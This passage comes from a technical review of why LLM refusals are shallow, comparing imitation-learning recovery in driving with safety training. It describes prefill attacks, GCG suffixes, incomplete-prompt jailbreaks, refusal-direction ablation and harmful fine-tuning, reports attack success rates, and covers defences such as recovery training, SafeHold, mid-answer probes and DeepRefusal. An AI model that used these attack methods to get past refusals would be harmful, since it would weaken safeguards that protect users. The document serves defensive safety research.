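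Bach and colleagues found stronger evidence by adjusting the model's token scores as it wrote. They lowered the score of every token that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, in proportion to the difference. This exaggerated the differences training had already made. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate of four-token prefills fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores on most general benchmarks moved by little more than a point, although a test involving toxic language dropped by almost five. The result suggests that the aligned model already leaned toward refusal after a harmful opening, but too weakly to produce a refusal.

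Running two models for every answer is expensive, so they also trained the correction into the model. The model learned to imitate a mixture that exaggerated the aligned model's preferences by 20%, with an added penalty on the 100 most base-favoured tokens in harmful answers. These are the success rates of longer prefills before and after:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
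| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

The method clearly helped, but the improvement doesn't confirm Bach and colleagues' explanation. The training included harmful prefixes, which ordinary refusal examples lack, and exposure to those prefixes may account for most of the improvement. In Bach and colleagues' own test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, adding recovery examples of the kind Qi and colleagues used reduced the attack success rate to 0.8%, almost the same result.

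Qwen-3's answers also show that reasoning about safety partway through can do little to prevent a harmful answer. Before the extra training, 145 of its 384 answers to prefilled requests included explicit reasoning about safety, and 136 of those were still harmful. Afterwards, 231 answers included such reasoning, and only 35 of those were harmful.

### Missing examples and weak gradients

The two theories predict different results from recovery training. A model assigns very low probability to a refusal directly after a harmful passage, so according to Lyu and colleagues the refusal should produce a strong gradient even late in an answer. If position weakens gradients, late recoveries should be harder to learn. Lyu and colleagues successfully trained models to recover at random points in an answer, which favours the predictability explanation.

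We can explain why supervised refusal training fails to teach recovery without either theory. In an ordinary refusal example, every late token follows earlier refusal text. Stronger gradients on those tokens would make the model better at finishing refusals, but it would still have no examples of stopping a harmful answer after starting it. Engineers found the same covariate shift in cloned driving policies.

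Weak gradients matter more for DPO, where harmful answers do appear in the training data as the rejected half of each pair. Late in such an answer, each token is fairly predictable from the ones before it, so training may do little to make that token less likely. Even when DPO lowers the probability of the harmful continuation, it doesn't show the model what should come next, which is like telling a driver that the car is in the wrong place without showing how to steer back.

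### Where prefilling is still possible

In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 downloadable models from six providers and got harmful answers from all of them by prefilling the start of the response.

A company can block prefilling on a model it hosts, but not on a model whose weights it has released. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended prefilling as a way to control Claude's answers. By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the new Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rejected any request that contained a prefilled answer. The October notes warn that programs that prefill answers on Claude Haiku 4.5 can fail on Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists the same restriction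 for the company's newest models and tells developers to instead use the system prompt, which holds their standing instructions to the model. Other companies set their own rules, so anyone planning a prefill test on a hosted model has to check whether that service allows it.

Blocking prefilling removes the easiest way to set a to 1, but it doesn't change r, so a model that reaches a harmful opening by another route is no more likely to recover than before. Hosted services can compensate with a separate filter. Claude Fable 5, for example, launched with classifiers that check both the request and the answer as the model generates it, and can stop an answer partway through. Someone running a downloaded model can leave such filters out, so for those models the ability to recover has to be in the weights.

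### Refusals that do not last

The calculation above assumed that an answer that opens with a refusal remains one. If refusals sometimes break down, the formula needs another term:

P(harmful answer) = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × s

where s is the chance that an answer opens with a refusal and turns harmful later. A model could then have a very low a and still give harmful answers most of the time.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, found a model like this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model, on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They then gave it 110 other harmful requests and grouped these by the probability the model gave to a refusal opening.

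| Probability of a refusal opening | Requests | Began with refusal, then turned harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Of the 110 answers, 83 began with a refusal and then gave harmful content. Even when the model was almost certain to open with a refusal, more than two-thirds of the answers turned harmful. A test of only the opening would have counted all 83 as safe.

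This limits how much of models' behavior autoregressive consistency can explain. Qi and colleagues' base models usually continued a refusal once it had begun, but the damaged code model usually didn't. The tendency to continue an answer the way it began depends on training, and a few hundred harmful examples were enough to override it. The grouped results come from a single model that Tian and colleagues deliberately damaged, so they don't show that refusals often collapse in models as released.

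After harmful training, the models' internal activations still contained information about which requests were harmful, but that information no longer led to a refusal. Tian and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of three such models. In the later layers, the classifiers separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, with a score above 0.97, where 1 is perfect. The same models complied with about 97% or more of harmful requests in a standard test.

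The proposed defence, SafeHold, trains the opening and the rest of the refusal together. During fine-tuning on a customer's data, one added loss keeps the first-token probabilities close to the original model's, and another trains the model to produce every token of a fixed refusal. Across five models and three tests of harmful coding requests, SafeHold reduced the average attack success rate from 95% to 23%. Using both losses worked better than using either alone in all 15 combinations of model and test.

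## How far the comparison between driving and text holds

The case for using perturbation training on refusing language models is an argument by analogy. It has three premises:

1. A driving network and a language model are both policies that act step by step on the results of their own earlier actions.
2. Both fail in situations that their training data left out.
3. In both cases, someone can supply the right action for those situations.

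If all three hold, training on deviations should help language models as it helped cars. The two problems are formally alike, but the explanation of why the systems fail needs changing, because harmful text is seldom unfamiliar to a language model. Corrections also work less well in text, because they can't undo what a reader has already seen and an attacker may have chosen the starting point.

### The same loop with simpler mechanics

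Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat writing as a decision process, as Arora and colleagues do. Writing is easier to imitate than driving because the effect of each action is known exactly, and because a model can pick the same token as the expert, whereas it can only approximate the expert's steering angle.

The second difference matters a great deal in theory. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct control systems in which disturbances die out by themselves. Even in these systems, when a smooth, deterministic policy learns only from demonstrations, its errors in use can exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. With discrete actions such as tokens, the growth is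 at most polynomial.

In their proof, the learner is in one of two possible worlds, each with its own expert, and has too little data to tell which. Each expert's corrections stabilise its own world but destabilise the other, so whatever corrections the learner copies, small errors grow in one of the two. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds but would imitate either expert poorly. In a simulation of such a system, random control inputs did worse than the learned policies at first but better later, because their errors did not build up.

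Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough and the expert's corrections steady the system. This supports driving engineers' decision to add off-centre examples. But the proof that errors grow exponentially assumes continuous actions and a learner that doesn't know how its actions change the world, and neither condition applies to text. Perturbations may therefore have helped cars partly by fixing a problem that language models don't have.

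### When copying is enough

The Ross and Bagnell bound, with its factor of T², starts from the average error per step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, get a better bound by measuring error over whole runs. Let ρ be the chance that the learner and a deterministic expert disagree anywhere in a run. Both produce the same run up to their first disagreement, so ρ is the same whichever of them is in control. If the total reward for a run lies between 0 and R, the learner loses at most Rρ, however long the run is.

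The usual training loss keeps ρ small. Adding up −log π over a run gives the negative logarithm of the probability of the entire run, so minimising it fits whole runs. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set of policies Π that includes the expert's, using n demonstrations. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where J is now expected reward, π* the expert and π̂ the learned policy. The length of the task does not appear. It would come back through |Π| if the policy had separate parameters for every step, but language models use the same parameters throughout.

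People do not write deterministically, and the error shrinks more slowly with a random expert than with a deterministic one, in proportion to 1/√n for n demonstrations. The guarantee also depends on the length of the answer if reward accumulates at every step. For refusal, however, we can give a single verdict on the whole answer. This fixes the maximum total reward, R, at 1, so the guarantee does not depend on length.

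The guarantee requires a network that can represent the expert. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, longer tasks did not noticeably widen the gap between learner and expert for a simulated walker or an Atari game, but they did in a toy language task where the network had to close a series of brackets in the right order. The expert networks for longer bracket sequences were also more complex. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if no available network matches the expert, next-token training can return a model whose error grows with length even though a much better model was available. Every objective that adds up losses token by token has this weakness, including those that use the expert's answers for states the learner itself reaches.

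Neither result offers protection against prefilling, which starts the model's response with a harmful prefix. A perfect refuser never produces such a prefix, so a policy can match it closely on ordinary runs without being able to recover from one.

One of Foster and colleagues' side results gives a better argument for recovery training. In their two-step task, the expert's first action is very hard to learn, but the correction at the second step is easy. A learner that can consult the expert after its own mistakes soon earns as much reward as the expert, while one that has only recordings needs far more data because it has to get the first step right. They call the example somewhat contrived, but refusal may be similar. No developer can foresee every wording that might lead a model to begin a harmful response, and stopping after such an opening could be a simpler rule to learn.

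### LeCun's argument and the replies

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has argued that language models which write token by token cannot stay correct over long outputs. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Training can lower the per-token error rate, e, but not eliminate it. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of an error-free output halves about every 70 tokens when e is 1% and about every 700 when e is 0.1%.

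The algebra is right, but it assumes that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent and that no error can be repaired. LeCun called independence a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). A reply in the forum thread *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* disputes the assumption that errors can't be repaired. A model that reasons in writing can give a wrong answer and then correct it, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer. Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which the text can recover from a wrong state, like the two-state road model in the background section.

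*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) instead questions the constant error rate. Most of the risk, on this view, sits in k key tokens that hold the text together, so that

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_non, the error rate for all other tokens, is much lower. Uneven errors don't help by themselves, though. An answer of 1,000 tokens with 20 key tokens at 1% and no other risk is correct 82% of the time, and so is one with a risk of 0.02% at every token. The formula gives a better outlook for long answers only if key tokens become scarcer as the text gets longer.

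For ordinary text, the stronger reply to LeCun's argument is that models can repair their errors, but the argument still has force where they can't. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes the underlying worry as models not knowing how to recover from their own errors. A model that has learned to refuse only at the start of an answer is close to this once a harmful answer has begun. It may correct a wrong sum midway and still be unable to abandon a harmful answer.

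### Recovering from garbled text

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), He, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a language model's own errors push it further and further off course. They trained a model on Wikipedia and had it continue four kinds of prefix: real text, its own text, real text with the words shuffled, and random words. If errors build up, the model should do clearly better after real text than after its own, and the gap should widen as the prefix gets longer.

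Continuations of real text and of the model's own text differed by about 1% on automatic measures of quality, and the gap did not widen as prefixes grew from 20 to 60 tokens. Human raters, scoring from 0 to 5, gave continuations of 60-token prefixes an average of 3.61 when the prefix was real text and 3.59 when the model had written it. Shuffled prefixes did more damage, lowering one quality score by 6–10%, but the damage faded as the model went on writing. Even after a prefix of random words, the model soon returned to recognisable English.

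These prefixes were short. Arora and colleagues let GPT-2 write up to 512 tokens and found that errors did build up. The two studies suggest that a small model can recover from a local disturbance but still accumulate errors over a longer text. The recovery that He and colleagues saw was also a return to ordinary prose. A model trained to predict prose will tend to return to it without special recovery examples.

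A fluent harmful answer gives the model nothing of that kind to recover from. Models learn from vast amounts of text that includes harmful material, and in Lyu and colleagues' measurements, harmful answers were about as predictable to the base models as refusals once either was under way. The second premise therefore needs rewording. Unlike a cloned driving network half a metre off-centre, which has no training for its position, a language model in the middle of a harmful answer has plenty of training for continuing it but lacks examples of stopping.

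Recovery training for cars adds situations that are missing from the driving data, whereas recovery training for refusal has to override a language model's tendency to continue an answer the way it began. The model needs that tendency almost everywhere else, since most useful answers stay consistent with how they start.

### What the prefix implies about the writer

The words so far also carry information about who is writing and what they want. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows with a small example how a model can misread that information when the words are its own. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. If the model then has to choose without knowing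 where the prize is, it picks a box at random and predicts with certainty that it will win, although its true chance is one half.

Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*. In the recordings, a hidden fact θ (here, where the prize is) influenced the expert's choice, but it had no influence on the model's. Suppose that people wrote the words x₁ and x₃ with some hidden intention θ, and the model wrote x₂ in between. Ordinary prediction in effect works out the intention from all three:

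P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂) · P(x₂ | θ, x₁) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(θ)

The correct calculation leaves out P(x₂ | θ, x₁), because a word the model picked isn't evidence of what the people had in mind.

They also simulated an expert who picked the best of five slot machines 60% of the time. An imitator that treated its own past choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. When the imitator learned only from the payouts, it ended up choosing mostly the best machine in all three runs.

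For refusal, θ could be the kind of writer producing the answer. Suppose that, given only a harmful request, a model assigns 99.9% probability to a writer who refuses and 0.1% to one who complies, and that the writer who complies is a million times more likely to produce a certain harmful opening. Once that opening is in place, ordinary prediction assigns 99.9% to the writer who complies. If the model didn't treat the opening as evidence, the writer who refuses would stay at 99.9%. The numbers are illustrative, and real models don't carry out this calculation explicitly, but the example explains how a few words can outweigh a strong tendency to refuse.

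A prefilled opening should, if anything, be a further reason to refuse, because the person who supplied it has shown more clearly what they want. But the text appears where the model's own words normally go, and nothing in it marks a different author. Ortega and colleagues also note that self-delusion matters little when other evidence is clear. A plainly harmful request is clear evidence, so a model could in principle learn to refuse it regardless of the text that follows.

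A similar problem occurs in driving. When the car stops at a yellow light, its driving model treats the car's current braking as evidence that it should brake. Engineers can hide the car's past motion from the model during training, but a language model needs its previous words to generate the next one.

As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the learner act and then training it on what the expert would do from there. DAgger does the same, but to cover unfamiliar situations, and its advantage shrinks as the learner comes to match the expert. The bias from hidden intentions, by contrast, remains however large the model or the dataset, which is one of the better reasons to expect that more ordinary refusal examples won't be enough. An example with a harmful opening followed by a refusal directly teaches the model that the words already in its answer don't determine what it should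 do next.

### Harder corrections

A car that drifts towards the kerb and returns within a second has usually done no harm. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) points out that a language model cannot roll back an early error by itself. The words therefore remain unless the system around the model can erase text. For text, the penalty u for one wrong action in Ross and colleagues' bound is at least as large as the harm done by what the reader has already seen.

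The harm a late refusal prevents therefore depends on where the dangerous details appear in the response. Late refusal works well against prefilling because the attacker supplied the opening and learns nothing from it, so a refusal at the first new token prevents nearly all of the harm. If the model wrote the opening itself after a manipulated request, each token before the refusal may reveal something useful to the attacker.

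Text also has no equivalent of physical distance. Pomerleau could shift his images sideways in small, even steps and reasonably expect the network to cope with the positions in between. Length in tokens is a poor substitute, because two twenty-token prefixes can differ in subject, tone and how much they reveal, and a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a passage. A developer therefore can't use the training prefixes to define a range and assume that the model will recover from everything within it.

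The largest difference is that cars mostly drift by accident. If a driving network recovers from 99% of the situations that its own mistakes lead to, the remaining 1% is a fair measure of the risk. The same figure would understate the risk for a language model under attack, because an attacker can keep trying prefixes until one works. Spencer and colleagues' coverage result doesn't hold against an attacker, who can choose a situation that the demonstrations never contain.

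The driving results are therefore better evidence about harmful openings that arise by chance than about ones somebody has searched for. Lyu and colleagues address the second kind by training on the worst states a search can find, which the driving projects described earlier did not need to do.

### Recognising harm deep in an answer

A model that continues a harmful answer may still contain the information that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to elicit it. In the text a chat model receives, a special marker opens the assistant's turn. The method inserts this marker again partway through an answer, in a separate copy of the text, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If the model writes a refusal, the system stops the original answer and shows the refusal. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged.

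A second version passes the model's internal activations at the inserted marker to a *linear probe*, without generating any text. The probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations and labels the answer harmful or harmless.

Zhang and colleagues needed long harmful answers to test both versions at many depths, so they fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They prefilled other models with the first part of these answers, from a few dozen tokens up to 2,500. On one set of requests, prefilling 25 tokens cut refusal from nearly 100% to below 10% in several open models. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. With the marker inserted, it refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 tokens.

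These are the refusal rates for Gemma-2-9b-it on four sets of requests after 500 harmful tokens. "Recovery training" is Qi and colleagues' method of fine-tuning the model on harmful openings followed by refusals.

| | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4% | 0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Recovery training | 58% | 56% | 47% | 61% |
| Marker inserted | 91% | 85% | 79% | 94% |
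| Linear probe | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |

The probe raised a false alarm in at most 1.8% of cases on eight sets of harmless questions, so it did not get these scores by flagging everything.

The probe's near-perfect scores call for some caution, because its harmful training answers and the test prefills came from the same tampered GPT model. The probe may partly have learned that model's style. It also worked on answers that the tested models wrote themselves after manipulated requests, reducing the average success rate of those requests on Gemma from over 50% to 2%. But a probe can show only that the activations contain information about harm, not that the model uses that information when it writes.

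The inserted marker is better evidence on that point, because the model itself produces the refusal. The marker starts a new turn after the harmful text, and refusal training has its strongest effect at the start of a turn. A plausible reading, in Ortega and colleagues' terms, is that the model then treats the harmful text as input it was given rather than output it is still generating.

### Teaching a skill or triggering one

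Driving networks had to learn how to recover. ChauffeurNet, for example, never recovered when trained without perturbations. The Gemma model in the table could already write a refusal, and one marker was usually enough to make it do so, but it lacked a trigger to start refusing in the middle of an answer.

Tian and colleagues' damaged models fit this picture, since they still separated harmful requests from harmless ones internally after they had stopped refusing. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that further training on harmless instructions weakened Gemma's tendency to refuse but did not remove its information about harm. In a recovery-trained Gemma model, 50 steps of this training cut refusals after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%. On a Gemma model given 1,000 steps, the probe still caught more than 99%.

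If recovery training mainly has to connect an existing judgement to an existing response, it may need fewer examples than teaching a new skill would. The connection may also be easy to break, so developers would have to recheck it after every later round of training. Inserting markers or running a probe avoids this problem, but only while the developer controls the system.

The trigger explanation doesn't fit every model equally well. In a small DeepSeek model trained to reason, inserting the marker worked less well, although the probe still detected nearly all the harmful answers. Such a model would probably need more training in how to refuse. Even Gemma, with the marker inserted, failed to refuse about one in five HEx-PHI requests.

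Recognition also takes time. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped at the very start of the answer and separated more cleanly as it went on. A refusal would prevent the most harm early in the answer, when there is the least evidence of whether the conversation is harmful.

A trigger can also be too narrow. The recovery training in the table placed its refusals within roughly the first hundred tokens of an answer. The trained model refused less often as the prefill grew longer, though with a 500-token prefill it still refused about half the time, far more often than the original model. It had learned to stop based partly on the harmfulness of the text and partly on how far into the answer the text was.

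## Choosing which deviations to inject

Recovery training can teach a model to recover in too narrow a range of situations, so developers have to decide how long to make the harmful passages, where in the answer to put them and how much to vary them. They can also draw the passages at random or search for the ones the model handles worst.

ChauffeurNet's engineers set fixed limits on how far they moved and turned the car. A method from robotics instead measures the learner's errors and sets the deviations to match them.

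### Matching the learner's own errors

Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, add noise to a demonstrator's controls, much as Codevilla and colleagues disturbed a driver's steering. They want the demonstrator to recover from the same situations that the trained robot will later get itself into, so they calculate the noise from the robot's errors:

1. The demonstrator performs the task several times, with a starting level of noise or none.
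2. The engineers train a policy on these demonstrations.
3. On demonstrations kept out of training, they compare the policy's action with the demonstrator's at every step. The differences show how large the errors are in each control and which controls go wrong together.
4. They scale this pattern of errors to the total error they expect from the finished policy.
5. The demonstrator performs the task again with noise drawn from the scaled pattern. The engineers retrain on all the data and can then repeat the process.

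For continuous controls, steps 3 and 4 amount to

Σ̂ = average of (π̂(x) − π*(x))(π̂(x) − π*(x))ᵀ

Σ = α / (T · tr Σ̂) · Σ̂

where π̂(x) is the policy's action in situation x, π*(x) the demonstrator's, T the number of steps and α the expected total error. The trace, tr Σ̂, adds up the average squared errors of the separate controls. For discrete actions, which are closer to tokens, the noise level is just the share of steps at which the policy and the demonstrator disagree.

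The theory behind DART limits how far the policy's total loss on the noisy demonstrations can differ from its loss in use:

difference ≤ T √(½ KL)

KL here compares the robot's runs with the noisy demonstrator's. Without noise, the demonstrator never makes the robot's mistakes, so KL is infinite. Laskey and colleagues prove that Gaussian noise makes it finite. This is a weak guarantee, because the loss per step is at most 1, so the difference in total loss over T steps can't exceed T anyway. The bound is tighter than T only when KL is below 2.

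The experiments are more convincing. On four simulated walking robots, DART did as well as DAgger's on-policy labelling. On the most complex robot, a humanoid, it needed a third of DAgger's computing time. DART's noise lowered the demonstrator's reward by only 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran during training earned over 80% less than the demonstrator. Noise of the same fixed strength in every control worked badly, so the benefit depended on fitting the noise.

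Laskey and colleagues also had four people teach a real robot to clear a path to a bottle in a crowded cupboard. Each policy learned from 40 demonstrations. The team injected noise larger than the measured error because a policy trained on so few demonstrations would probably make larger errors in use. Plain cloning succeeded 49% of the time. Noise at three times the measured error raised this to 79%, but noise at six times raised it to only 72%, perhaps because it made demonstrating too hard.

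DART would add almost no deviations if applied literally to refusal, because a model that refuses nearly every plain harmful request has a measured error near zero. An attacker, not the model, decides how often harmful openings occur. Developers have to guess which openings an attacker will use unless they collect openings from the model while it is under attack.

### How deep the harmful opening should go

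*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* describes a simple version of recovery training that later studies use as a baseline. Qi and colleagues started from the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat and collected 256 triplets, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They kept the first k tokens of the harmful answer and trained the model to continue with the refusal. Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal from the first token. Otherwise they drew k uniformly from 1 to 100.

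The training minimises

0.2 × E[−log π(r | x, h≤k)] + 0.8 × E[−log π(y | z)]

where h≤k is the harmful opening, z an ordinary request and y the original model's own answer to it. The second term is a *benign anchor*, which keeps the model's normal behaviour in place. Recovery from a harmful opening gets about a tenth of the total weight, since k is above 0 in only half of the safety examples.

The harmful opening appears only as context, and the loss covers the refusal that follows, so the model isn't trained to write the opening. Codevilla and colleagues took the same precaution by recording the driver's steering without the disturbance.

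The table gives attack success rates before and after this training. MaliciousInstruct, like HEx-PHI and AdvBench, is a set of harmful requests. GCG automatically searches for text that, when added to a request, makes the model more likely to begin its response by complying.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
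| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Retraining reduced general usefulness only slightly. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, judges preferred the retrained model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

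All four prefill lengths are within the trained range of 1 to 100 tokens, so the top half of the table shows how well the model handles deviations like those it was trained on. The suffix attacks are a harder test of transfer, and the model improved less on them. This is probably because the suffix stays in the request while the model tries to recover, and no training example contained such a suffix.

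The protection weakens beyond the trained range, as Zhang and colleagues showed with 500-token prefills. They argue that this kind of training only moves the point of failure deeper into the answer, and that attackers can respond with longer prefills.

Raising the upper limit is an obvious remedy, but uniform sampling would then rarely produce short openings. If k ranged from 1 to 3,500, roughly the average length of Zhang and colleagues' harmful answers, fewer than 3% of draws would be 100 tokens or shorter. Short openings matter most when the model has written the harmful text itself, because an early refusal then prevents more of the harm. Sampling on a logarithmic scale would give equal weight to openings of 1–10, 10–100 and 100–1,000 tokens. Qi and colleagues did not try this, so its benefit is speculative.

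### Where in the answer the harm begins

A test can differ from the training data in ways other than depth. Lyu and colleagues compared versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on different deviations, using Qi and colleagues' safety data. They trained one model on plain refusals and another on refusals that followed a harmful opening of exactly 50 tokens, and included ordinary requests in the training data for both.

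They then tested the models with harmful passages of four lengths. Some passages came at the start of the answer, as in a normal prefill. Others came at a random point after the answer had begun as a refusal. These are the attack success rates on HEx-PHI:

| Training | Position of harmful passage | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 75 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | Start | 75.3% | 80.4% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
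| Refusals only | Later | 76.6% | 80.4% | 83.6% | 85.8% |
| 50-token openings | Start | 3.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 20.9% |
| 50-token openings | Later | 18.4% | 22.3% | 27.6% | 34.3% |

Training on extra refusal examples left the model with almost no protection, while training on 50-token openings helped in every case. But the failure rate after training on openings more than doubled when the opening grew from 50 tokens to 100. It also more than doubled when a 50-token passage came later in the answer instead of at the start, even though the answer had begun as a refusal. A 25-token passage in the middle caused failures almost as often as a 100-token opening.

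NVIDIA's small robot had a similar gap because training on sideways shifts did not teach it to correct its heading. Lyu and colleagues' model transferred some of its skill to later positions, but a developer who tested only 25-token prefills would see a failure rate of 3.8% and miss the 34.3% rate on longer ones.

Part of the length gap may come from using a single training length. Lyu and colleagues chose 50 tokens to keep the experiment simple, and suggest drawing the length at random as a variation. Qi and colleagues already vary the length from 1 to 100 tokens, but they always place the deviation at the start of the response.

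### How varied the wording should be

Harmful passages also differ in wording, which can vary in many more ways. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, studied harmful requests that break off mid-sentence and leave the model to finish them. They sorted the phrases that invite a continuation into nine kinds. They then used a method they call *abrupt refusal tuning*, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 unfinished requests of three kinds, each followed immediately by a refusal.

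Even among the kinds of deviation used in training, the model improved markedly on only one. On most of the kinds left out, it barely changed or got slightly worse, giving more harmful answers and refusing later. Kim and colleagues think the model learned a shortcut, reacting to a distinctive phrase instead of recognising a harmful continuation. A common phrase would not work as a signal to refuse because it appears in too many harmless sentences.

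The same tuning made Qwen3-4B refuse sooner, but more of its answers contained harmful material and the quality of its text fell. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in style, because Qwen usually reinterprets a harmful request safely rather than refusing outright.

These results are only indirect evidence about prefilling, because the unfinished sentence was in the request, not in the model's answer. They do suggest that a model can learn less than expected from a thousand examples built around a few stock phrases. Qi and colleagues used only 256 triplets but took their openings from full answers to different requests, which may be one reason their training generalized to other attacks.

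Kim and colleagues also found that models tended to finish a harmful sentence before refusing, so some training passages should stop mid-sentence. If every passage ended with a full stop, the model would be trained to refuse only at the ends of sentences, where it is already most likely to refuse. Cutting the answer at a random token, as Qi and colleagues did, avoids this without extra work.

### Random or worst-case deviations

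No training set can include every harmful passage, so Lyu and colleagues searched for difficult ones. They took the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer and inserted them at 32 random positions in the matching refusal, cutting off the rest of the refusal each time. They scored all 32 results and trained the model to give the full refusal after the highest-scoring one.

The score compares how readily the model continues the harmful text with how readily it starts refusing again:

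Φ = H − R

H is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the next part of the harmful answer. R is the same average for a short refusal opening. Lyu and colleagues calculate this average for four such openings and use the most likely one.

Suppose at one position the model typically gives each harmful token a probability of 50% and each refusal token 10%. The score is ln(0.5/0.1), or about 1.6. At another position the probabilities are 40% and 1%, so the score is ln(0.4/0.01), or about 3.7. The search picks the second position, where the harmful text is slightly less likely but a refusal is much less likely.

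This training cut the attack success rate for passages inserted later in the answer to 2.7–5.9%, compared with 18.4–34.3% after training on 50-token openings. It did not improve resistance to ordinary prefills, which succeeded 6.5% of the time at 25 tokens and 21.2% at 100. A random position in a long refusal rarely falls at the start, so the training included few or no harmful openings without a refusal before them.

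The gain for later passages also appeared in two other models, but the effect on prefills varied. With 100-token prefills, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed 23.1% of the time after search-based training and 29.0% after training on openings. Gemma-2-9b-it failed 29.2% of the time after search-based training and 22.6% after training on openings. Developers who want protection in both places should probably include both kinds of example.

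These comparisons don't show that searching for the worst position was necessary. They include no model trained on the same passages at randomly chosen positions, so the improvement may have come from varying the position alone. The search scores 32 positions with five continuations each, or 160 continuations for every training example. Random positions require no scoring, so they are the sensible thing to try first.

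The search is also much narrower than an attacker's, because it chooses the worst of 32 positions for one fixed passage, while an attacker can change the passage too. Even so, the search-trained Llama-2 model resisted attacks not used in its training. GCG's success rate on 200 harmful requests fell from 34.5% to 2.5%. On this test, Lyu and colleagues compared the search-trained model only with the original, so simpler recovery training might account for much of the drop.

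### Disturbing the model's activations

Developers can disturb the model's internal activations instead of its text, so they don't have to guess an attacker's wording. Researchers have found a *refusal direction* in many models, a pattern of activation closely tied to refusing. They estimate it by subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. Adding this pattern makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. Many attack prompts weaken activation along the same direction.

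Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, use this in a method called DeepRefusal. While the model trains on refusals, they remove the refusal direction at random places in the network:

h′ = h − r̂(r̂ᵀh)

Here h is the activation at one layer and token, and r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The product r̂ᵀh measures how much of the direction is present, and the formula subtracts that much. The method selects each layer with probability p, and then each token within a selected layer with probability p. At the preferred setting of p = 0.5, this affects about a quarter of all layer-token pairs. The model has to learn to refuse even when its usual mechanism is partly missing.

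DeepRefusal also trains on harmful openings of 20 to 25 tokens. Xie and colleagues tested the two kinds of deviation separately and together on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with these attack success rates:

| Deviations in training | Prefilling | GCG suffix | Request disguised as code | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 62.0% | 58.8% | 83.5% |
| Harmful openings | 3.0% | 50.0% | 46.7% | 77.7% |
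| Disturbed activations | 83.7% | 50.0% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| Both | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

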